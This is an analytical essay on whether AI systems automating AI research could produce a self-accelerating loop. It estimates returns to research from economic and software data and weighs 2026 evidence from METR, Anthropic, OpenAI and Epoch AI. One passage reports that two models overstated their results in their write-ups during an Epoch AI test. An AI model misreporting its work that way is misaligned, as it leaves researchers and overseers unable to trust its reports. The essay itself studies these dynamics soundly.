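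In this example, the super-exponential phase contributes only a factor of ten, and the exponential phase contributes the remaining factor of 100,000. The split depends on how short the rounds can get. If the minimum were one second instead of one day, the AI would make nearly all of its gains before the rounds stopped getting shorter, and it would reach the ceiling in the first half of April.

The growth rate also rises less steeply as the rounds near their minimum length, so even a super-exponential curve that fits the second phase well would eventually overestimate growth. Progress can be disruptive without being super-exponential. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

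## Estimates of the returns to research

If AI systems did all AI research on a fixed stock of computers, progress would speed up with returns to research, λ/β, above 1 and slow down with returns below 1. AI systems don't yet do all AI research themselves, but human researchers already duplicate each other's work (reflected in λ) and find that new ideas get harder to come by (reflected in β), so economists can estimate the ratio from how much research past progress has required.

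### One growth rate divided by another

In Jones's equation, a technology, A, improves by a steady percentage only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β. L^λ grows λ times as fast as research effort, L, and A^β grows β times as fast as the technology. With g_L and g_A for the growth rates of effort and technology, this means that λg_L = βg_A, and so

λ/β = g_A / g_L

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or 21.5 times in all. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise is about 4.2 doublings, and 21.5 divided by 4.2 gives returns of about 5.

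The method needs only two numbers, but it can give very inaccurate estimates if growth isn't steady. For example, a team of constant size still makes some progress while its effort grows by 0% a year, so the division gives infinite returns.

It also cannot separate λ from β. Returns of 0.5 are consistent with λ = 1 and β = 2, or with λ = 0.5 and β = 1. The loop slows down in both cases, but the return exponent, p = 1 + λ − β, is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

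### Crops, chips and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues tested the common assumption in economics that a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant percentage growth rate. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. In the US economy, this number rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while productivity growth slowed somewhat, so growth per researcher fell 41-fold.

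In an earlier version of the study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) list β for each case. They set λ to 1, so the returns to research are 1/β.

| What improved | Period | β | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
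| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Sales of listed US companies | three decades | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Each crop has two values because Bloom and colleagues measured research both as seed research alone and as seed research plus work on crop protection, such as pesticides. For cotton, β is 2.5 with seed research alone. With the broader measure, growth per researcher rose and β is −0.9.

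"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" gives no β for medicine because it measures medical output in units such as new drugs rather than as a percentage growth rate. New drugs per researcher fell by 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015. Progress against cancer per unit of research fell by 5.7% a year if research is measured by clinical trials, but by only 0.6% a year if it is measured by publications. These figures suggest that medical ideas are getting harder to find, but they don't show whether a loop would speed up.

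If each of these technologies could supply its own researchers, in numbers proportional to its level, chips would have a p of 1.8 and their level would blow up. The whole economy, with a p of about −1.4, would grow more slowly than the square root of time. Chips have the highest returns in the table even though their research productivity fell 18-fold, because that fall came from a huge increase in research effort. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept expanding chip research because better chips are useful for almost everything.

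Even the economy's low returns to research could allow a blow-up. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, consider an economy in which machines do the research and part of the output pays for more machines. If α is the percentage rise in output from 1% more machines, the economy blows up when the returns to research plus α exceed 1. The published 2020 estimate of the returns for the US is 0.32, so with an α of 0.4 the sum would be only 0.72. But if machines could also replace workers in production, α would approach 1 and the sum would approach 1.32.

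### Chess programs and other software

AI research is mostly software research, which may behave differently from farming. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues measured its efficiency by how much less computing it needed to play equally well, and counted a gain of about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day on the project's testing platform.

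Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the growth-rate method gives returns of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues also fitted Jones's equation to 255 measurements of efficiency. They allowed for random jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network. The fit gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and returns of 0.825, about a third of the growth-rate estimate.

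The two answers differ because Stockfish's efficiency was not growing at a steady rate. With returns of 0.825, effort that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. The fitted equation implies that Stockfish was still in a period of easy gains and that its growth rate was falling.

The standard error of the 0.825 estimate is 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1. If Stockfish could do its own research, the best estimate of p would be 0.92. At that value, efficiency would grow roughly as the twelfth power of time, which is slower than exponential growth but hard to distinguish from it for a long time.

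For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of efficiency improvement. They measured effort by the number of people publishing on each subject. They also had to make starting assumptions about the parameters, and chose broad ones that allowed returns anywhere from about 0.03 to 37.

| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Central estimate of returns | 90% range | Growth-rate method |
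|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

All four central estimates imply a blow-up if AI takes over the research, but only the range for logic solvers lies entirely above 1. Even that range is weakly supported, because its two-year doubling time combines Moore's law with a remark in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The ranges also assume that the equation is right, and one growth rate per field isn't enough to test that.

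### From efficiency to AI research

Eth and Davidson used these results in their 2025 report for Forethought. They gave most weight to the estimate for computer vision, returns of about 1.4, because that field is closest to the research behind today's leading AI systems. As a rough check, they compared efficiency gains across algorithms of all kinds with growth in the number of US programmers and computer science graduates. The median algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the workforce measure grew by about 7% a year, which gives returns of about 4. They advise taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

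They then made three adjustments:

- The computer-vision estimate covers only the efficiency of training. Later improvements, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools, multiply the gains from training, and so do methods that make it run faster. This might raise returns by up to a factor of two.
- Efficiency measures largely miss new abilities, such as following instructions in a conversation. Including them might plausibly double returns again. The range is now about 1 to 4.
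- Past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments, but the loop that Eth and Davidson study has a fixed amount. They therefore cut the range to about 0.5 to 2.

The final range depends heavily on the first two adjustments, which are judgements rather than measurements. Without them, the computer-vision estimate, halved to account for fixed computing power, would be 0.7, and the loop would slow down.

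The next table shows how much the outcome depends on where in the range the true value lies. It assumes that AI does all the research, that the first doubling of software takes a month and that λ is 1.

| Returns to research | Where the value comes from | Time to improve a thousandfold | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | bottom of Forethought's range | 85 years | never |
| 0.825 | Stockfish | 21 months | never |
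| 1 | the border | 10 months | never |
| 1.2 | median in Davidson and Houlden's simulation | 6.3 months | after 9.2 months |
| 1.44 | computer vision | 4.6 months | after 5.2 months |
| 2 | top of Forethought's range | 3.3 months | after 3.4 months |

When returns are close to 1, a small error in the estimate can change the long-run forecast entirely. The software blows up after 31 months if returns are 1.05 but never blows up if they are 0.95, and no study comes near the precision needed to distinguish the two. The time to the first thousandfold improvement is less sensitive, at 9 months with returns of 1.05 and 12 months with 0.95.

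A smaller λ also narrows the differences, because extra researchers then speed up progress less. With Stockfish's λ of 0.39, a thousandfold improvement at returns of 0.825 would take 13 months instead of 21.

### Whose effort counts?

The estimate of 5 for chips depends on which research you count. If you count only the semiconductor share of each company's research, effort rose 8-fold and the returns are about 7. If you count only Intel's research, effort rose 347-fold and the returns are about 2.5. The returns for chips are well above 1 in both cases, but an error of this size would make most of the software estimates useless.

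Ideas also cross from one field to another. Ho and Whitfill, in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, give the example of residual connections, a way of linking the layers of a neural network. Language models use them, but the inspiration came largely from computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses some of the research effort. Similarly, Bloom and colleagues left out the falling price of light because it depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add up this research.

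Bloom and colleagues answer that borrowed ideas make researchers look more productive, so borrowing can't explain a fall in research productivity unless it has declined. This supports their finding that ideas get harder to find, but borrowing could still bias estimates of the exact size of the returns.

A more basic doubt is whether the measured effort caused the progress at all. In the US economy, research effort and productivity both rose so steadily that 66 yearly observations contain only about as much information on the separate values of λ and β as three independent ones. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that effort had no effect. If they assume that it had some effect, as most people would, they still estimate returns of about 0.25, but the data alone don't establish that assumption. For Stockfish, they found a statistically significant effect, but developers may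 have run more tests because the program was improving quickly, and Erdil and colleagues found no good way to rule this out.

### OpenAI as a test case

Ho and Whitfill avoided counting papers by looking at one company. They estimate that between 2022 and 2025 OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, and that computing accounted for about two thirds of the cost of research. In continuous growth rates, which you get by taking natural logarithms, effort grew by

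0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15 a year

Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, a growth rate of 1.1. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives returns of about 0.96.

This figure leaves out academic researchers, whose ideas OpenAI also uses. Their numbers and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Including them would lower the estimated growth of research effort and could raise the estimated returns above 1.

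The efficiency figure is at least as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list five estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve. Some cover only pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and others cover all of model development. The table combines each estimate with the same growth in effort, 1.15 a year.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Returns to research |
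|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.35 |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5-fold | 0.80 |
| Pretraining, without separating scales | 3-fold | 0.96 |
| Whole process, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.09 |
| Whole process, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.0 |

The highest estimate dates from 2026. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold gain and a threefold rise in effort, which puts the returns at exactly 1. Someone who agrees with them on everything else but trusts a different row can conclude that the loop would fizzle or that it would blow up.

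### Credit that belongs to computers

All the AI estimates come from years in which computing power grew enormously. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which let the same people run more experiments. That part of the progress would disappear in a self-improvement loop with fixed computing power.

Ho and Whitfill work out a moderate version of this problem, in which extra researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computing. If computing contributes two thirds of research effort and AI labour one third, the returns relevant to the self-improvement loop are a third of the measured returns. The estimate for OpenAI falls from 0.96 to 0.32, and the estimate for computer vision falls from 1.44 to 0.48. All the estimates in their essay drop below 1.

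Forethought's cut is smaller, and Eth and Davidson give several reasons for expecting AI researchers to manage with less computing power. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. AI could also check experiments for mistakes before running them and stop them as soon as the result is clear. Small experiments can be informative too. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. These are plausible ways to reduce the problem, but we can't determine from them whether a factor of two is a better guess than a factor of three.

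A related problem is that researchers usually can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they attribute to algorithms any rise in capability that more computing power doesn't explain. In the simplest version, capability is C = A × T, where A is the level of algorithmic progress and T is training compute, and they calculate A as C/T.

The usual calculation goes wrong if algorithms work better on larger computers. In the earlier example, capability is min(A, T) × T, which equals T² when the algorithms are good enough (A ≥ T). If developers build a computer ten times as powerful and the algorithms are still good enough for it, capability rises a hundredfold. The calculation attributes a factor of ten to the computer and another factor of ten to new algorithms, even though no new algorithms were discovered.

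Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found evidence that real algorithms behave somewhat like this. The first two rows of the table above come from their work, with gains of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. Cunningham and colleagues regard this as conclusive evidence against the simple formula. Eth and Davidson had raised a similar worry that each new generation of hardware may have brought its own easy discoveries, so easy discoveries would run out sooner if hardware stayed fixed.

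Developers could focus less on large scales if computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that academic laboratories, which have less computing power, already look for better ways to use small training runs. AI researchers with a fixed stock of computers would have the same incentive. No one knows how fast they would find such improvements, because the leading companies have never had to rely on this kind of search.

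### Far outside the data

Economists designed Jones's equation for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In a loop run by AI, effort could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Ho and Whitfill object that the equation doesn't limit how much work researchers can do in parallel. It implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, even though some experiments take longer than that and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

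The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of software limits how much extra researchers can achieve. This version removes the absurd result but is harder to estimate. Such a limit wouldn't necessarily make the loop fizzle, but forecasts that ignored it would be far too high for the loop's early speed.

Ord points out that the AI researchers in this model become more numerous but not cleverer. Ho and Whitfill note that even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change little. Allowing for intelligence could push the estimates either way. Cleverer researchers might be worth far more than extra ones, which would raise the returns. But if the aim is to increase intelligence itself, the measured returns would fall, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than software efficiency.

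### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that further statistics on the same historical data will add little, and they propose experiments instead:

- Train models while varying the algorithms and the data separately, to find out how much progress comes from better data. If it is most of it, they would consider an explosion through software alone less likely, although AI might also learn to produce better data.
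- Give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. This would measure directly how far a shortage of computers holds back research.
- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can make progress with cheap experiments.

The third kind is the hardest to carry out, because a test at the largest scale costs as much as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions of the second kind, such as using AI agents in place of human researchers. Companies could also ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both, which would be cheaper still.

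Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study, published in July 2026, that compared how much people and an AI agent could speed up the training of a small language model for the same money. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. This suggests that spending more on the same agent has sharply diminishing returns, at least on one well-studied task. However, the agent's ability stayed fixed, whereas in a self-improving loop each round of research would also produce a better agent.

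## Evidence from AI laboratories in 2026

The returns to research measure how much a technology improves when researchers do more work. A self-improvement loop also depends on how much more research a better technology makes possible. There is little historical data on this second link, because AI did hardly any research before 2025. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues combined the two links in a rough estimate of how strong the loop in AI development has become.

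### A threshold of 15% per point

Their calculation multiplies three factors:

loop strength = returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per log unit of algorithmic efficiency

A log unit is an increase by a factor of e (about 2.7). The formula describes one cycle of the loop, in which better algorithms raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the better model helps researchers do more, and the extra research produces better algorithms. If the loop strength is above 1, each percentage gain in efficiency leads to a larger one, so progress can accelerate even if staff and computing power stop growing.

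The first factor is about 1 and the third about 6.5, both estimates from earlier sections. The middle factor is unknown, but it has to be greater than

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

One ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by more than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than 15%.

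For a rough idea of the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at the time had not clearly found that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI. If research effort also rose fourfold, the gain per point was

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087

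or about 9% when compounded. The loop strength is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make researchers almost 12 times as productive.

In Jones's equation, a loop strength of 0.56 with returns of 1 gives a return exponent p of 1 − 0.44β. If β is 1, for example, p is 0.56. With staff and computing power fixed, algorithmic efficiency would keep growing, but by a smaller percentage each year.

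The 9% is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first ten of the 16 points made researchers 1.3 times as productive, and the last six raised their productivity to four times the original level. Each of the first ten points would have added less than 3%, and each of the last six about 19%, which is above the threshold.

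The threshold could also be wrong. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate, instead of threefold, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If this has made research effort grow faster than threefold a year, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher.

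In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How reliable is the fourfold gain?

The figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. The calibration also mixes two models, since the poll was about Mythos Preview but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

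People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's trials with software developers, tasks took 19% longer with AI in early 2025 (METR, 2026). METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026, but its newer data are weak. METR had cut participants' pay, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably measure how long developers worked when they ran several AI agents at once. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

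The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR (2026) suggests two reasons: AI may write longer code for the same job, and people may use it to write code they would never have bothered to write themselves. Such code might be only 5 to 20% as valuable as normal code.

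*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, estimates with low confidence that Anthropic's researchers were sped up about 1.55 times. Over 16 points, that is 2.7% per point instead of 9%. Even a fourfold gain in labour doesn't raise research effort fourfold, because experiments also need computing power. If labour and computing power count equally, research effort doubles, which is about 4% per point.

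### Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled

These figures all describe how much researchers do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead estimates how fast the models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, doing about as much work as 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

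METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

| Models or method | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
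| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR says the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace could explain the public models alone. Newer, unreleased internal models fit that explanation less well, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

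METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably helped to start it in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have helped to estimate the first factor in the calibration more precisely.

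Anthropic's own estimate for the summer was similar. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

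### Why a doubling doesn't require a self-sustaining loop

A loop below the threshold can still double the pace of progress for years, if staff and computing power keep growing. Suppose they continue to grow at their old rates, and that returns to research are 1. The loop strength, L, then has the same effect as the multiplier k in a chain of improvements, so the pace eventually rises by a factor of

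1 / (1 − L)

| Gain in research effort per ECI point | Loop strength | Long-run pace relative to no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 0.18 | 1.2 times |
| 7.7% | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 8.7% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 12% | 0.8 | 5 times |
| 15% or more | 1 or more | no limit |

The September calibration and METR's November finding are therefore compatible. If the loop strength is 0.56, progress should eventually run at 2.3 times its old pace without the loop ever sustaining itself. The faster pace lasts as long as the staff and their computers keep growing, because AI multiplies the staff's work. In the earlier equation dC/dt = gC + aC^p, the outsiders worked independently of the technology, so the growth rate returns to g when p is below 1.

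In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses the doubling in the pace of AI progress to estimate how much help researchers must be getting. Growth in training compute supplies part of that progress and hasn't sped up, so the pace of algorithmic progress must have more than doubled. If algorithms were responsible for half the old pace, they must now improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if that matters as much as labour, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress requires nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates the required increase in labour at four to nine times.

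Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more each year to maintain the new pace. This raises her estimate of the current gain to about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold with their newest internal models.

A much larger reported productivity gain doesn't necessarily mean a stronger loop. A twelvefold gain would reach the threshold if it had come from only 16 ECI points, but the newest models score higher than Opus 4.8, so it may have taken more. If it took 25 points, the gain per point in the calibration is about 10%, close to the earlier 9%.

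It is also uncertain how far additional labour speeds up progress. Redwood Research estimated that researchers who worked four times as fast would speed up AI progress 1.75-fold, while METR guessed in a July note that a 3.5-fold gain would be enough to double it. Cotra's estimate of the gain needed is much higher, partly because it includes the rising difficulty of ideas. According to her essay's subtitle, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on whether the loop strength rises above 1, which a single doubling can't establish.

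### What AI agents achieve alone

Another way to judge the loop is to measure how many research tasks AI completes. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

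Suppose a researcher's whole job consisted of such tasks, and checking the agents' work took no time. A researcher who did only the tasks the agents failed would be 1.3 times as productive if the agents completed 23% of them, and 1.85 times as productive if they completed 46%. The real gain could be larger, because agents can also help with tasks they don't finish, or smaller, because researchers may not give agents their hardest tasks.

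OpenAI also reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Cunningham and colleagues had no data on such spending, although it offers a second way to estimate the middle factor in their calibration. They cite older work implying that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more AI researchers. Extra AI researchers raise total research effort in proportion to AI's share of research spending, so

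gain in effort per point = (0.15 to 0.30) × AI's share of research spending

At the upper value, AI use must make up just over half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold. At the lower value, even a share of 100% falls slightly short. OpenAI's figure doesn't give the share because it leaves out salaries and the computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the range of 15 to 30% is out of date.

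Inventing something new seems harder for AI than completing a task. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether two models could develop a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. Each model spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results don't measure invention.

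METR's July study supports the same conclusion. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR started its AI agents from the 78th record and gave each up to $10,000 for computing and operating costs. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while two older models made no verified improvement.

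METR summarised each result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent would achieve more. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, while human work on the whole contest cost an estimated $250,000. METR based its human cost figures on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, and considers the figures very uncertain.

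Anthropic measured far larger gains in a similar test, in which Claude speeds up code for training a small model. The average speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The speedrun gains were probably smaller because people had already made 78 rounds of improvements before the agents began, so the easy gains were gone, as in the apple-picking model. AI companies presumably work on both fresh code, where agents do very well, and core algorithms that experts have optimised for years.

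Laboratories also mostly use AI together with human researchers, who can choose the problem and abandon dead ends while agents do the rest. METR didn't test this combination in the speedrun, or the models released after Opus 4.8, so the study gives little information about how much AI now speeds up human researchers.

### The loop, more chips or a single step?

Measuring AI's contribution to research isn't enough to tell whether progress is speeding up. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company attributed this to more computing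 power and organisational investment.

Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said in an interview published on 29 November that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements can be true, because if ideas are getting harder to find, the company may need AI's work just to keep its old pace. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement that could replace the October figures.

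Faster progress at Anthropic may similarly have had causes other than AI's help. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is a different quantity. Tadepalli uses a model in which

research progress = labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

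If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they produce more ideas to test, so the company has good reason to give them K times the computing power. AI labour then accounts for only 55% of the combined effect. If this split is applied to METR's 80%, AI labour accounts for 44% of the whole acceleration and the extra computing power for 36%.

Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. If chips were scarce or expensive, Anthropic would have bought fewer, and more of the credit would belong to AI labour. If a company buys chips because AI has made its researchers more productive, those chips are an outside input when the loop includes only software, but part of the loop when it includes the wider economy.

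The leading AI companies had more money to spend. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

A new training method can also speed up progress without help from AI agents, as reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers did in 2024 and 2025. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that two years at the faster pace would let models handle tasks about ten times as long as they otherwise could, a lead equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They would keep this lead even if progress then slowed back down.

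In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration is a delayed version of the one OpenAI's models went through in 2024. The best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast that year, mainly because the scores of OpenAI's models did. Anthropic's models show no acceleration in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, since they weren't good enough yet, so it isn't obvious that they caused the later one. If the self-improvement loop had doubled the industry's pace again, the best scores should by now be rising about four times as fast as before 2024.

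The latest scores are somewhat above the old trend line, but not by enough to fit a fourfold rise. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, ahead of the trend and five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a few days later. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, so the gain since then is about 19 points a year, almost 1.4 times the trend of 14 since September 2024. This is a crude estimate because it uses only two models.

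### Observations that would tell them apart

Suppose a developer's index had been rising by 14 points a year and then rises by 28. The possible causes make different predictions for later years:

| Cause of the doubling | If staff and computing power keep growing at their old rates | If they stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| A burst of hiring and chip buying | the pace returns to about 14 | the pace falls further |
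| A new training method | the pace returns to about 14 once developers have exploited the method | the pace falls further |
| A loop of strength 0.5 | the pace stays near 28 | the pace gradually falls |
| A loop of strength above 1 | the pace keeps rising | the pace eventually rises anyway |

The last column distinguishes a self-sustaining loop from the other cases, but no leading company is likely to hold its staff and computers constant to test for one. Companies could instead publish how much each input has grown, including computing power for experiments and for AI agents. Outsiders could then estimate how much progress those inputs would have produced at the old returns to research and subtract it from the observed progress.

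A steady pace of 28 points would fit either a weak loop or a method that developers haven't finished exploiting. To tell which, a company would have to measure AI's help directly. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of how much a more capable model helps researchers. For example, a company could give a new model to some research teams a month before the others and compare how much they discover. If the new model scored three ECI points more and those teams achieved 30% more with the same computing power, the gain would be about 9% per point. This calculation wouldn't require anyone to guess how productive the teams would be without AI.

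Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain per point is rising. Even with the loop below the threshold, an increase from 7.7% to 12% per point would take the long-run pace from twice the old one to five times. If the pace rises for a year or two, the loop could therefore already be sustaining itself, or it could be getting stronger but still depend on more people and chips.
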